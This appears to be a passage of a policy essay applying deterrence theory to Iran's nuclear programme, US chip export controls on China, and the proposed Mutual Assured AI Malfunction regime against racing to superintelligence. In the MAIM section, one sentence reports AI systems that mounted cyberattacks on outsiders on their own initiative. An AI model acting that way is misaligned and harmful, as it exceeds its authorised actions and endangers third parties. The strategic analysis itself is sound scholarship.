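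In 2015 Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for relief from sanctions. For a while Iran benefited from restraint, and inspectors reported that it was keeping to the limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran later raised enrichment to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent used in weapons. Iranian leaders learned from the withdrawal that they could comply and still be punished, which lowers r in every later negotiation.

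Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. The attack wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but it also ended most inspections. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lost track of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, potentially enough for ten bombs. Iran suspended all cooperation with the agency, then agreed in September to allow some inspections. The UN restored its sanctions the same month, and Iran stopped carrying out the agreement.

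American and Iranian officials were still negotiating in Geneva on 26 February 2026. The talks ended without a deal (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, 2026), and two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days it allowed for a final agreement passed without one.

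Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that the strikes have slowed Iran's nuclear programme but not eliminated it. Most of the uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening. Kikar HaShabbat's *חמישה חודשים של מלחמה* ("Five months of war") cites James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who estimated that Iran could build a bomb in under a year if left alone.

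The attacks have not made Iran's leaders more willing to compromise. In July, American analysts expected the strikes to leave Iran's demands unchanged (Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026). By September they thought that Iran had grown more confident, and that more sanctions might lead it to escalate (Ynet's *US intelligence*). Iran can also still retaliate. An American estimate, made with low confidence, is that it has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left (Yeni Şafak's *Iran retains an estimated 1,500-2,500 missiles, WSJ reports*). The same article reports that Gulf states have warned Washington against renewed fighting because they fear retaliation, so Iran is deterring some of the opponents that are trying to deter it.

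Open support for a bomb has grown inside Iran. In September a member of parliament called for nuclear tests as soon as possible, and 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called for a debate on leaving the treaty. But Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that Iran remains a member. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that a senior security official said in September that Iran still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons and that its decision on the treaty would depend on how the United States behaves.

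In the running example, an attack can damage a programme and still strengthen the case for it. Suppose strikes cut the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5 and raise the cost of trying from 10 to 20. The value of acting falls from 70 to 30, and its advantage over restraint shrinks from 50 to 10. But if the attack also convinces the government that it needs a bomb to survive, B might rise from 100 to 150, and if it convinces the government that restraint will not protect it, r might fall from 20 to −10. Acting is then worth 55, and its advantage over restraint is 65, larger than before the strikes. Nobody can measure these quantities for Iran, and a government that wants a bomb more may still be less able to build one.

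In Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم* ("We must not fall into the trap of building an atomic bomb"), the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian accepts that a country which showed nuclear restraint and was then attacked may conclude that only a bomb can keep it safe. He still opposes building one, because he thinks Iran would be most exposed to attack after it left the treaty and before it had a weapon that could deter anyone.

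The strikes have also made it harder to tell whether Iran is holding back. In November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Iran replied that it could not discuss restarting inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Before June 2025, inspectors could have warned other governments if Iran had moved its uranium. Those governments now rely on satellites and spies, so Iran is less likely to be caught early if it secretly rushes to build a bomb.

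## Have chip export controls raised the price of frontier AI for China?

Bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme but gave its leaders more reason to want a bomb. The United States has used a milder form of denial against China's AI industry. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to the chips that train and run the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. Chinese developers now have a small fraction of American developers' computing power, yet the best downloadable Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American models on sale.

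### The controls in December 2026

The US Commerce Department loosened its chip export controls at the start of 2026 and tightened them at the end. In December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, then replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review in a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that the sales will not delay chips for American customers, and sales to China cannot exceed half of sales in the United States. The buyer must screen whoever uses the chips, and an American laboratory must test them.

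H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China also incur a 25 per cent tariff, which in Cooter's terms is a price rather than a sanction. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the government never agreed to sales of the generation in between.

In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was limiting imports to push companies towards Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about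 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

The tightening came two days later. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one in another country, because the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing power was not an export. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, the 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. Exporters also now need a licence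 to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company.

The controls on chipmaking machines have more gaps. ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch government has blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and sales of the best machines of the older type, DUV, since 2023. Chinese companies can still buy other DUV machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would end most of those sales and stop foreign engineers from servicing certain machines already in China. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), an Economist article in the Hindustan Times, predicts that Congress will decide within weeks whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill.

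### What China could do to escape them

A penalty that China faces whatever it does gives it no reason to change its behavior. Suppose the United States wanted China to accept a limit on the size of the models it trains. Ignoring the limit is worth 300 to the Chinese government, and access to American chips is worth 500. If the United States withholds the chips either way, China is better off by 300 if it ignores the limit. If the United States sells the chips only while China keeps to the limit, China is better off by 200 if it complies.

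The controls have mostly been of the unconditional kind.

| Control | How a Chinese company could escape it |
|---|---|
| Refusal to license Nvidia's newest chips | Move its headquarters, and any parent company's, out of China |
| Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Screen users and secure the chips, though approval also depends on American supply |
| Limit on rented computing power | Rent less than the threshold, or use it for the exempted product-recommendation systems |
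| Ban on the most advanced lithography machines | No change in its conduct would help |

Nothing in the table depends on how large a company's models are, how carefully it tests them or whether it publishes them. The stated purpose of the January rule was to protect American leadership in AI, and the stated purpose of the November rule was to stop companies getting round the existing controls.

More expensive chips could also deter without any condition attached, but only if they made the whole attempt worth less than restraint. If the cost of trying rose from 10 to 1,000 for the earlier actor with a prize of 10,000, acting would still be worth 7,000, compared with 20 for restraint.

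The United States has sometimes changed its controls in response to China's actions, but those actions concerned trade. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was part of a truce in which China paused new limits on its exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In that exchange, China was deterring the United States at least as much as it was being deterred.

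Restrictions on particular companies could reward a company for cutting its ties to the Chinese military, but the department has applied them loosely, and a company that can get the chips anyway has little reason to cut those ties. The New York Times found an empty building at the listed address of New Matrix, a company with an H200 licence whose owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises that investigation and also lists Baidu and BYD, which had earlier been linked to the military, among the approved buyers.

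The November rule does contain deterrent threats, but they target third parties. Data centres already selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to American chips. The department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Only days earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Malaysia was already responding to American pressure.

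### How much computing power China has

In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview from autumn 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that China has chips of its own design equal to about one million H100s. The United States has the equivalent of more than 30 million. Chinese companies can also use almost another million in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. Zakaria warns that everyone's figures are uncertain, but even the worst case in the interview leaves the United States with ten times as much computing power as China.

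About half the computing power in Zakaria's two Chinese figures is therefore rented, which is why the November rule matters. The rule might not remove all of that rented power, because its threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked centres. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres without triggering the rule. That would be enough to serve customers, but training one large model across the ten centres would require linking them, and the rule would then count them together.

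Beijing has added to the shortage by turning away the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. By the November rule's measure, an H200 is about equal to an H100, so those chips would have increased Zakaria's figure for China's own stock by about 60 per cent. Beijing presumably either expects domestic chips to replace them fairly soon or worries more about depending on American suppliers than about the next year's AI models.

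Chinese chips are expensive to make. China's biggest chipmaker, SMIC, produces Huawei's Ascend AI chips on DUV machines, which must expose each wafer several times to draw details that newer machines could draw in fewer steps. According to The Economist, only about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work, against the usual 80 per cent, so SMIC has to process twice as many wafers for the same number of working chips. An analyst at Bernstein, a broker, believes Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. If so, their costs will rise relative to Nvidia's with each new generation of chips.

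### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models seem to be months behind the frontier rather than years, even with perhaps a fifteenth to a thirtieth of the computing power. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

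Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese open models trail by four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The older *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure is probably closer to practical ability.

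Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, explains part of the narrow gap. *On Kimi K3*, from thezvi, puts the lag of Moonshot's earlier model at about six months and attributes some of its ability to distillation, which needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Moonshot also says that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning extra computing power into ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. That is a small offset to a fifteenfold or greater shortage of computing power, especially since American companies are improving their methods too.

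The lag in downloadable models is not a good measure of the controls' effect, though. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though no export control stops Amazon from buying chips. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

A shortage of chips should limit how much a country can do with its models more than how good its best model is. Users, automated researchers and the experiments that lead to the next model all need computing power. The recommended setup for running Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A company with thirty times as many chips can run thirty times as many copies, even if its rival's model is nearly as good. On this view, the controls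 have raised the price of using frontier AI on a large scale much more than the price of having one impressive model.

### What smugglers and sellers stand to lose

Denying China chips works only if the chips stay where the law allows. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang blamed buyers several sales down the chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken any rule.

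Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren citing reports that chips sold to the company had turned up in Shanghai. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. The Justice Department is still looking into the case two years after the investigation began, which gives would-be smugglers little reason to expect swift punishment.

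Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil fine for a violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, and a deliberate violation can bring a criminal fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. If a reseller buys servers for $100 million and sells them to a Chinese customer for $150 million, the profit is $50 million and the maximum civil fine is $300 million. That fine deters the reseller if it puts the chance of paying above one in six. But a shell company with $5 million in the bank can't pay such a fine, so the remaining deterrent is prison, which deters only people whom American prosecutors can reach.

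Nvidia earns the same on a chip wherever it ends up, so it gains from smuggling only through the extra sale, not the smuggler's premium. While customers elsewhere would buy every chip it can make, that gain is close to zero. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, but the company's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that its backlog of orders would make up for it (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). If Kress is right, turning away a doubtful buyer costs Nvidia almost nothing today, though it would cost a good deal more if demand fell.

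The law also gives sellers a reason not to check where their chips end up, because the November rule applies to an exporter that has "knowledge" of where its chips will be used. American regulations count deliberate blindness as knowledge, but prosecutors find that harder to prove than knowledge shown in an email. Better tracking would help by raising p. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was introducing tracking software, a new chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Two bills that would add controls on chip exports, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support in both parties.

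### Slower, or more independent?

Huang argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China, and that China would refuse any chip Nvidia had deliberately weakened (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but Beijing's refusal of most of the H200s, a stronger chip than the ones he had in mind, suggests that he underestimated its reluctance. Domestic chips had largely taken over the market by the time the first H200s arrived, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Local suppliers' share of China's spending on chipmaking tools also rose, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

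Some of this would have happened anyway. The Chinese government was promoting domestic chips years before 2022, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies' behaviour is better evidence that American chips remain hard to replace. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sought and received American approval for more than 400,000 H200s, and Chinese developers rent chips abroad on a scale that would make little sense if Huawei's were as good and as plentiful. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies and, later, made their government more determined to do without American suppliers.

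Banning Nvidia's chips helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by giving them customers, but banning lithography machines hurts them by limiting what they can sell. In 2024 and 2025, China bought about 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines a year, nearly two-thirds of the company's exports of this more capable kind of DUV machine. American and Dutch policy together therefore largely favored Huawei, by keeping out much of its foreign competition while letting in the equipment to make replacement chips.

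Nick Brown, who runs a think tank on technology policy, told ChinaTalk that if purchases continue at that rate, China could approach or match American production of AI chips within a decade. He thinks a ban on DUV machines could preserve the American lead into the 2030s. The Economist opposes the MATCH Act because it would cut the supply of ordinary chips for cars and electronics, and because sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) adds that Chinese engineers who could no longer get machines serviced might take them apart and copy them. Brown's case is stronger if lithography is as hard to copy as he says, and ASML's long lead suggests that it is. But China could retaliate by restricting raw materials, as it did in 2025, and an American government that gave way once may do so again.

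As China's own chips improve, the United States also has less to offer in exchange for a change in conduct. In the earlier example, access to American chips was worth 500 to China, so it would agree to a limit that it would gain 300 by breaking. If better Chinese chips reduced the value of that access to 200, China would refuse the same offer, even if it believed that the United States would keep its word.

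## Would the threat of sabotage stop a state from racing to superintelligence?

Export controls don't reward Chinese developers for holding back, but a threat of sabotage could target only those who race ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state trying to reach superintelligence first should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this prospect can deter it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age, and think the United States and China are already in it.

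### From spying to missiles

A country with the only superintelligence could speed up all its weapons research at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that reveal every submarine in the ocean, AI that finds mobile missile launchers, and defences that shoot down any surviving missiles. A rival facing those could no longer retaliate, and its survival would depend on the winner's goodwill. The rival would be no safer if the winner lost control of its AI, because a hostile AI would threaten every country. For similar reasons, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

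The red line that Hendrycks and colleagues stress is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They picture 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A developer with a six-month head start would make five years of ordinary progress before its competitors began.

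A rival that detected such a project could respond in several ways, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as a ladder.

| Response | Examples | Effect in the deterrence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Reading developers' messages, watching their buildings | None directly, but it shows when to act |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing the model | Lowers q and raises k; theft lowers B |
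| Open cyberattack | Disabling data centres or power plants, deleting code | Lowers q and raises k |
| Physical attack | Missiles against data centres or their power plants | Lowers q and raises k |
| Wider hostilities | Threats to things that have nothing to do with AI | Raises pS |

Most of the ladder is denial. Only the threat to unrelated assets is plainly punishment.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation. Under MAD, a state responds after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival's project succeeds, since afterwards it may be unable to act at all. The saboteur can also stay anonymous, because a spoiled training run sets a project back even if nobody knows who spoiled it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is less encouraging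 than they intend, since the strikes on Iran gave the country more reason to want a bomb.

Michael Mazarr, the RAND political scientist who led the study of 39 American deterrence cases, thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to strike first.

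Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need upkeep. They want governments to tell each other which responses to expect, build data centres far from cities, admit inspectors, and leave their AI projects unfortified against attack. The superpowers left themselves exposed in a similar way in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

### Could a rival see the line?

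*Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden action must require crossing a red line, which the deterrer must be able to monitor and explain clearly. The deterrer must also have the capability and will to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must be larger than the gain from the action, and the opponent must weigh the two.

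Abecassis thinks MAIM's weakest point is its red line. AI takes over research gradually. If it does 60 per cent of a laboratory's research in spring and 65 per cent in autumn, no particular day marks the crossing, and a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The state need not even aim to automate research, because a model that is better at programming in general will also be better at AI research. A foreign intelligence service has to judge this progress from stolen messages, when even developers struggle to predict what a new model will do and keep improving it after training.

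Spies might also watch the wrong things. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data matter too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington admitted they were surprised. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence.

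False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency judges each project correctly nine times in ten. It would flag about 9 of the real bids and 19 harmless projects, so if every flagged project were attacked, about two attacks in three would hit the wrong target. A government that expects attacks on its harmless projects has less reason to keep them harmless.

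Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be blackmail over projects that might be harmless.

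Critics and defenders also disagree about how much time a rival would have to respond. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to interfere. Both positions rest on forecasts, and a government would have to plan for the shorter timeline.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "destructive enough", yet nobody has taken down the power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that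 no plane would be.

Both examples show that a vague threshold can deter, but in both the act is obvious. Everybody notices a blackout, and radar shows where the plane is. Automated AI research is hidden, so a government could cross the line without either side knowing. A vague threshold probably works well against large, visible steps, such as a giant government project whose stated aim is superintelligence, but badly against a company that quietly hands more of its research to AI.

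### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI projects easy targets. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Spies could get into most companies through a single flaw in an iPhone or an office messaging service. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so engineers might blame a sabotaged run on bad luck.

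Abecassis thinks attacks like these would only cause delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can return to a saved copy. Even Stuxnet left most of Iran's centrifuges running, and AI chips are spread across many sites with different owners. In the war games he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

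Sabotage may also get harder with time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if particular data centres are sabotaged, so a state will eventually need fewer chips, in fewer conspicuous places, to train an equally capable AI. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. If developers also use AI to find and fix their own security flaws, cyberattacks may stop working before missiles do, which would leave a rival with only missile strikes, the most dangerous response.

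Delay still matters if the benefit depends on being far ahead. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that the gap between countries' AI threatens a state's security, however capable the AI is in absolute terms. American developers seem to be only a few months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese sabotage delayed them by six months, they would lose their lead and most of the feared advantage, even though their work continued.

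Sabotage has the opposite effect when the leader carries it out. If the United States sabotaged Chinese laboratories, the delay would widen its lead and make an American monopoly easier to reach. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is therefore less mutual than its name suggests. It restrains a leading country that expects its rivals to interfere, but it also gives that country a way to win by sabotaging them.

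### Would a state dare?

The threat of retaliation can deter a state from sabotaging a rival's AI projects. AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering an attack on an American data centre would have to weigh that, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, particularly if it wasn't sure the attack would work. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

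Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change. They write that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that governments will see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence once they understand what superintelligence could do. They may be right, but a saboteur needs other governments to agree before it attacks. Otherwise it will look like the aggressor and face the consequences.

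The escalation ladder is meant to make the threat more believable at each step. A state that has degraded a training run and then knocked out a cooling system has shown that it is serious and given the other side time to back down. This works only if the other side can tell deliberate escalation from accident. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be* reports that AI systems from several laboratories have mounted cyberattacks on outsiders on their own initiative, and that Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched one during a test. If an American model broke into a Chinese data centre by mistake, Beijing could easily mistake it for a step on the ladder.

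States would most readily carry out the responses that do the least damage. Governments already spy on and hack each other, so few would doubt a threat to do more of it. Strikes on enough data centres to stop a national programme would do far more damage, but Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably prevent the strike.

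Delaney has estimated the odds for a case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney notes that they affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. The 25 per cent also includes cases in which China actually attacks, so the chance that the threat alone would hold a state back may be lower.

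### Halting may cost as much as sabotage

MAIM faces a deeper objection even if a rival can see when a state crosses the line and is able and willing to wreck its project. In an essay that Hendrycks and Khoja quote and respond to, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue that halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, because it loses the programme either way. If so, the threat of sabotage gives the state little reason to halt.

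This is the rule that a threat deters only if it makes acting worse than holding back. Suppose the earlier actor, with its prize of 10,000, ends up with 20 whether it halts its programme or saboteurs destroy it. If racing lowers its payoff by 10, it gains by racing whenever its chance of success is above about one in 1,000. To deter it, saboteurs would have to stop practically every attempt, and nobody claims they could.

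A rival is willing to risk war only if it believes that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, and a state that shares this belief has the strongest reason to race. If both expect only a modest advantage, the racer is easier to deter, but the rival has less reason to try.

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result by looking at accidents. Two countries are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the country that deployed it wins V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs *each* country D. The country that deploys expects

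πV − (1 − π)D − I

and a country that waits while its rival deploys expects

−(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and deploying is better whenever V is greater than I/π. With I at 10, D at 1,000 and π at 0.5, that means any prize above 20. But deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 1,020. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 500, a country expects to lose 260 by deploying and 500 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys. If D doubles, the losses become 760 and 1,000, and it still deploys.

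Countries have more reason to race when each believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. The expected loss is then 600 from waiting and 410 from deploying, even if winning the race brings no benefit. The more a country fears a disaster, the more reason it has to deploy first.

Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead if the first country waits. If both waited, each would get zero instead of losing 260. Tan contrasts his model with an earlier one from RAND, where countries choose whether to start racing and can keep holding back if the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. In both models, fear of disaster can prevent a race more easily than it can stop one that has already begun.

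A loss that falls only on the country that deploys does not cancel out. If that country alone lost a further 300, it would expect to lose 560 by deploying and 500 by waiting, so it would wait. Tan has in mind a large deposit that a developer forfeits for deploying AI without a safety certificate. Threats to a racing state's other assets would work the same way, though Tan warns that a country might accept even a heavy penalty to gain dominance.

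Sabotage that only blocks projects is a weaker deterrent, because it applies to both countries. Suppose either country can stop the other's deployment 80 per cent of the time. With the same prize of 500, the country that deploys first expects to lose 60 and the one that waits expects to lose 100, so both still race. They would stop only if sabotage worked more than 96 per cent of the time. But both countries are much safer, because most of the dangerous projects never finish and the expected loss from racing falls from 260 to 60.

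### What the defenders can answer

Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. Their first answer to Rehman and his colleagues is that the threat makes a racing state spend money and time before anyone attacks. It has to disperse its chips, vet its staff and perhaps build underground, which leaves less for research. If this raises the cost of racing from 10 to 1,000 in the example, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent. But states pay for protection because it improves their chance of success, and if spending 1,000 on bunkers raised that chance to 30 per cent, the state would go ahead.

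Their better answer is that a rival can deter the most dangerous *methods* without deterring the race. The objection assumes that a state has to give up its whole AI programme to be safe from sabotage. If the red line covers only fully automated research, the state can stay behind it and keep everything else, including its ordinary models, data centres and the economic growth they bring, much of which it would lose in an attack.

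Suppose staying behind the line is worth 3,000 to a state and a successful recursion is worth 10,000. With an 80 per cent chance of success and no threat of sabotage, the state chooses the recursion. If saboteurs can cut that chance to 25 per cent, and failure would leave the state with nothing, the recursion is worth 2,500 and the state holds back. Saboteurs have to be able to stop most attempts for the threat to work. If restraint were worth only 20, the same threat would not deter the state, because saboteurs would have to be able to stop practically every attempt.

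This is marginal deterrence, and it fails if the saboteur breaks its side of the bargain. A rival that also attacks ordinary AI projects, by mistake or to get ahead, takes away the reason to stay behind the line. A rival that secretly runs its own recursion does the same, because a state that is about to lose gains far less from restraint. The objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr is therefore strong against a broad threat to stop a country's AI progress and much weaker against a narrow one. But the narrow line is hard to see. Abecassis prefers to draw it much earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can observe. That would be easier to enforce, but states would have to give up far more, and the objection would regain its force.

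Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree to make any country that breaks an agreement lose more than it gained. This satisfies the deterrence condition in theory, but a country that succeeded in building superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Manheim partly relies on the future superintelligence to correct the wrong, which would deter only a government that expected the AI to share this idea of justice.

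### Exposed or protected?

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) drew the opposite lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack achieves little and nobody is tempted to try. Mazarr's version also includes formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

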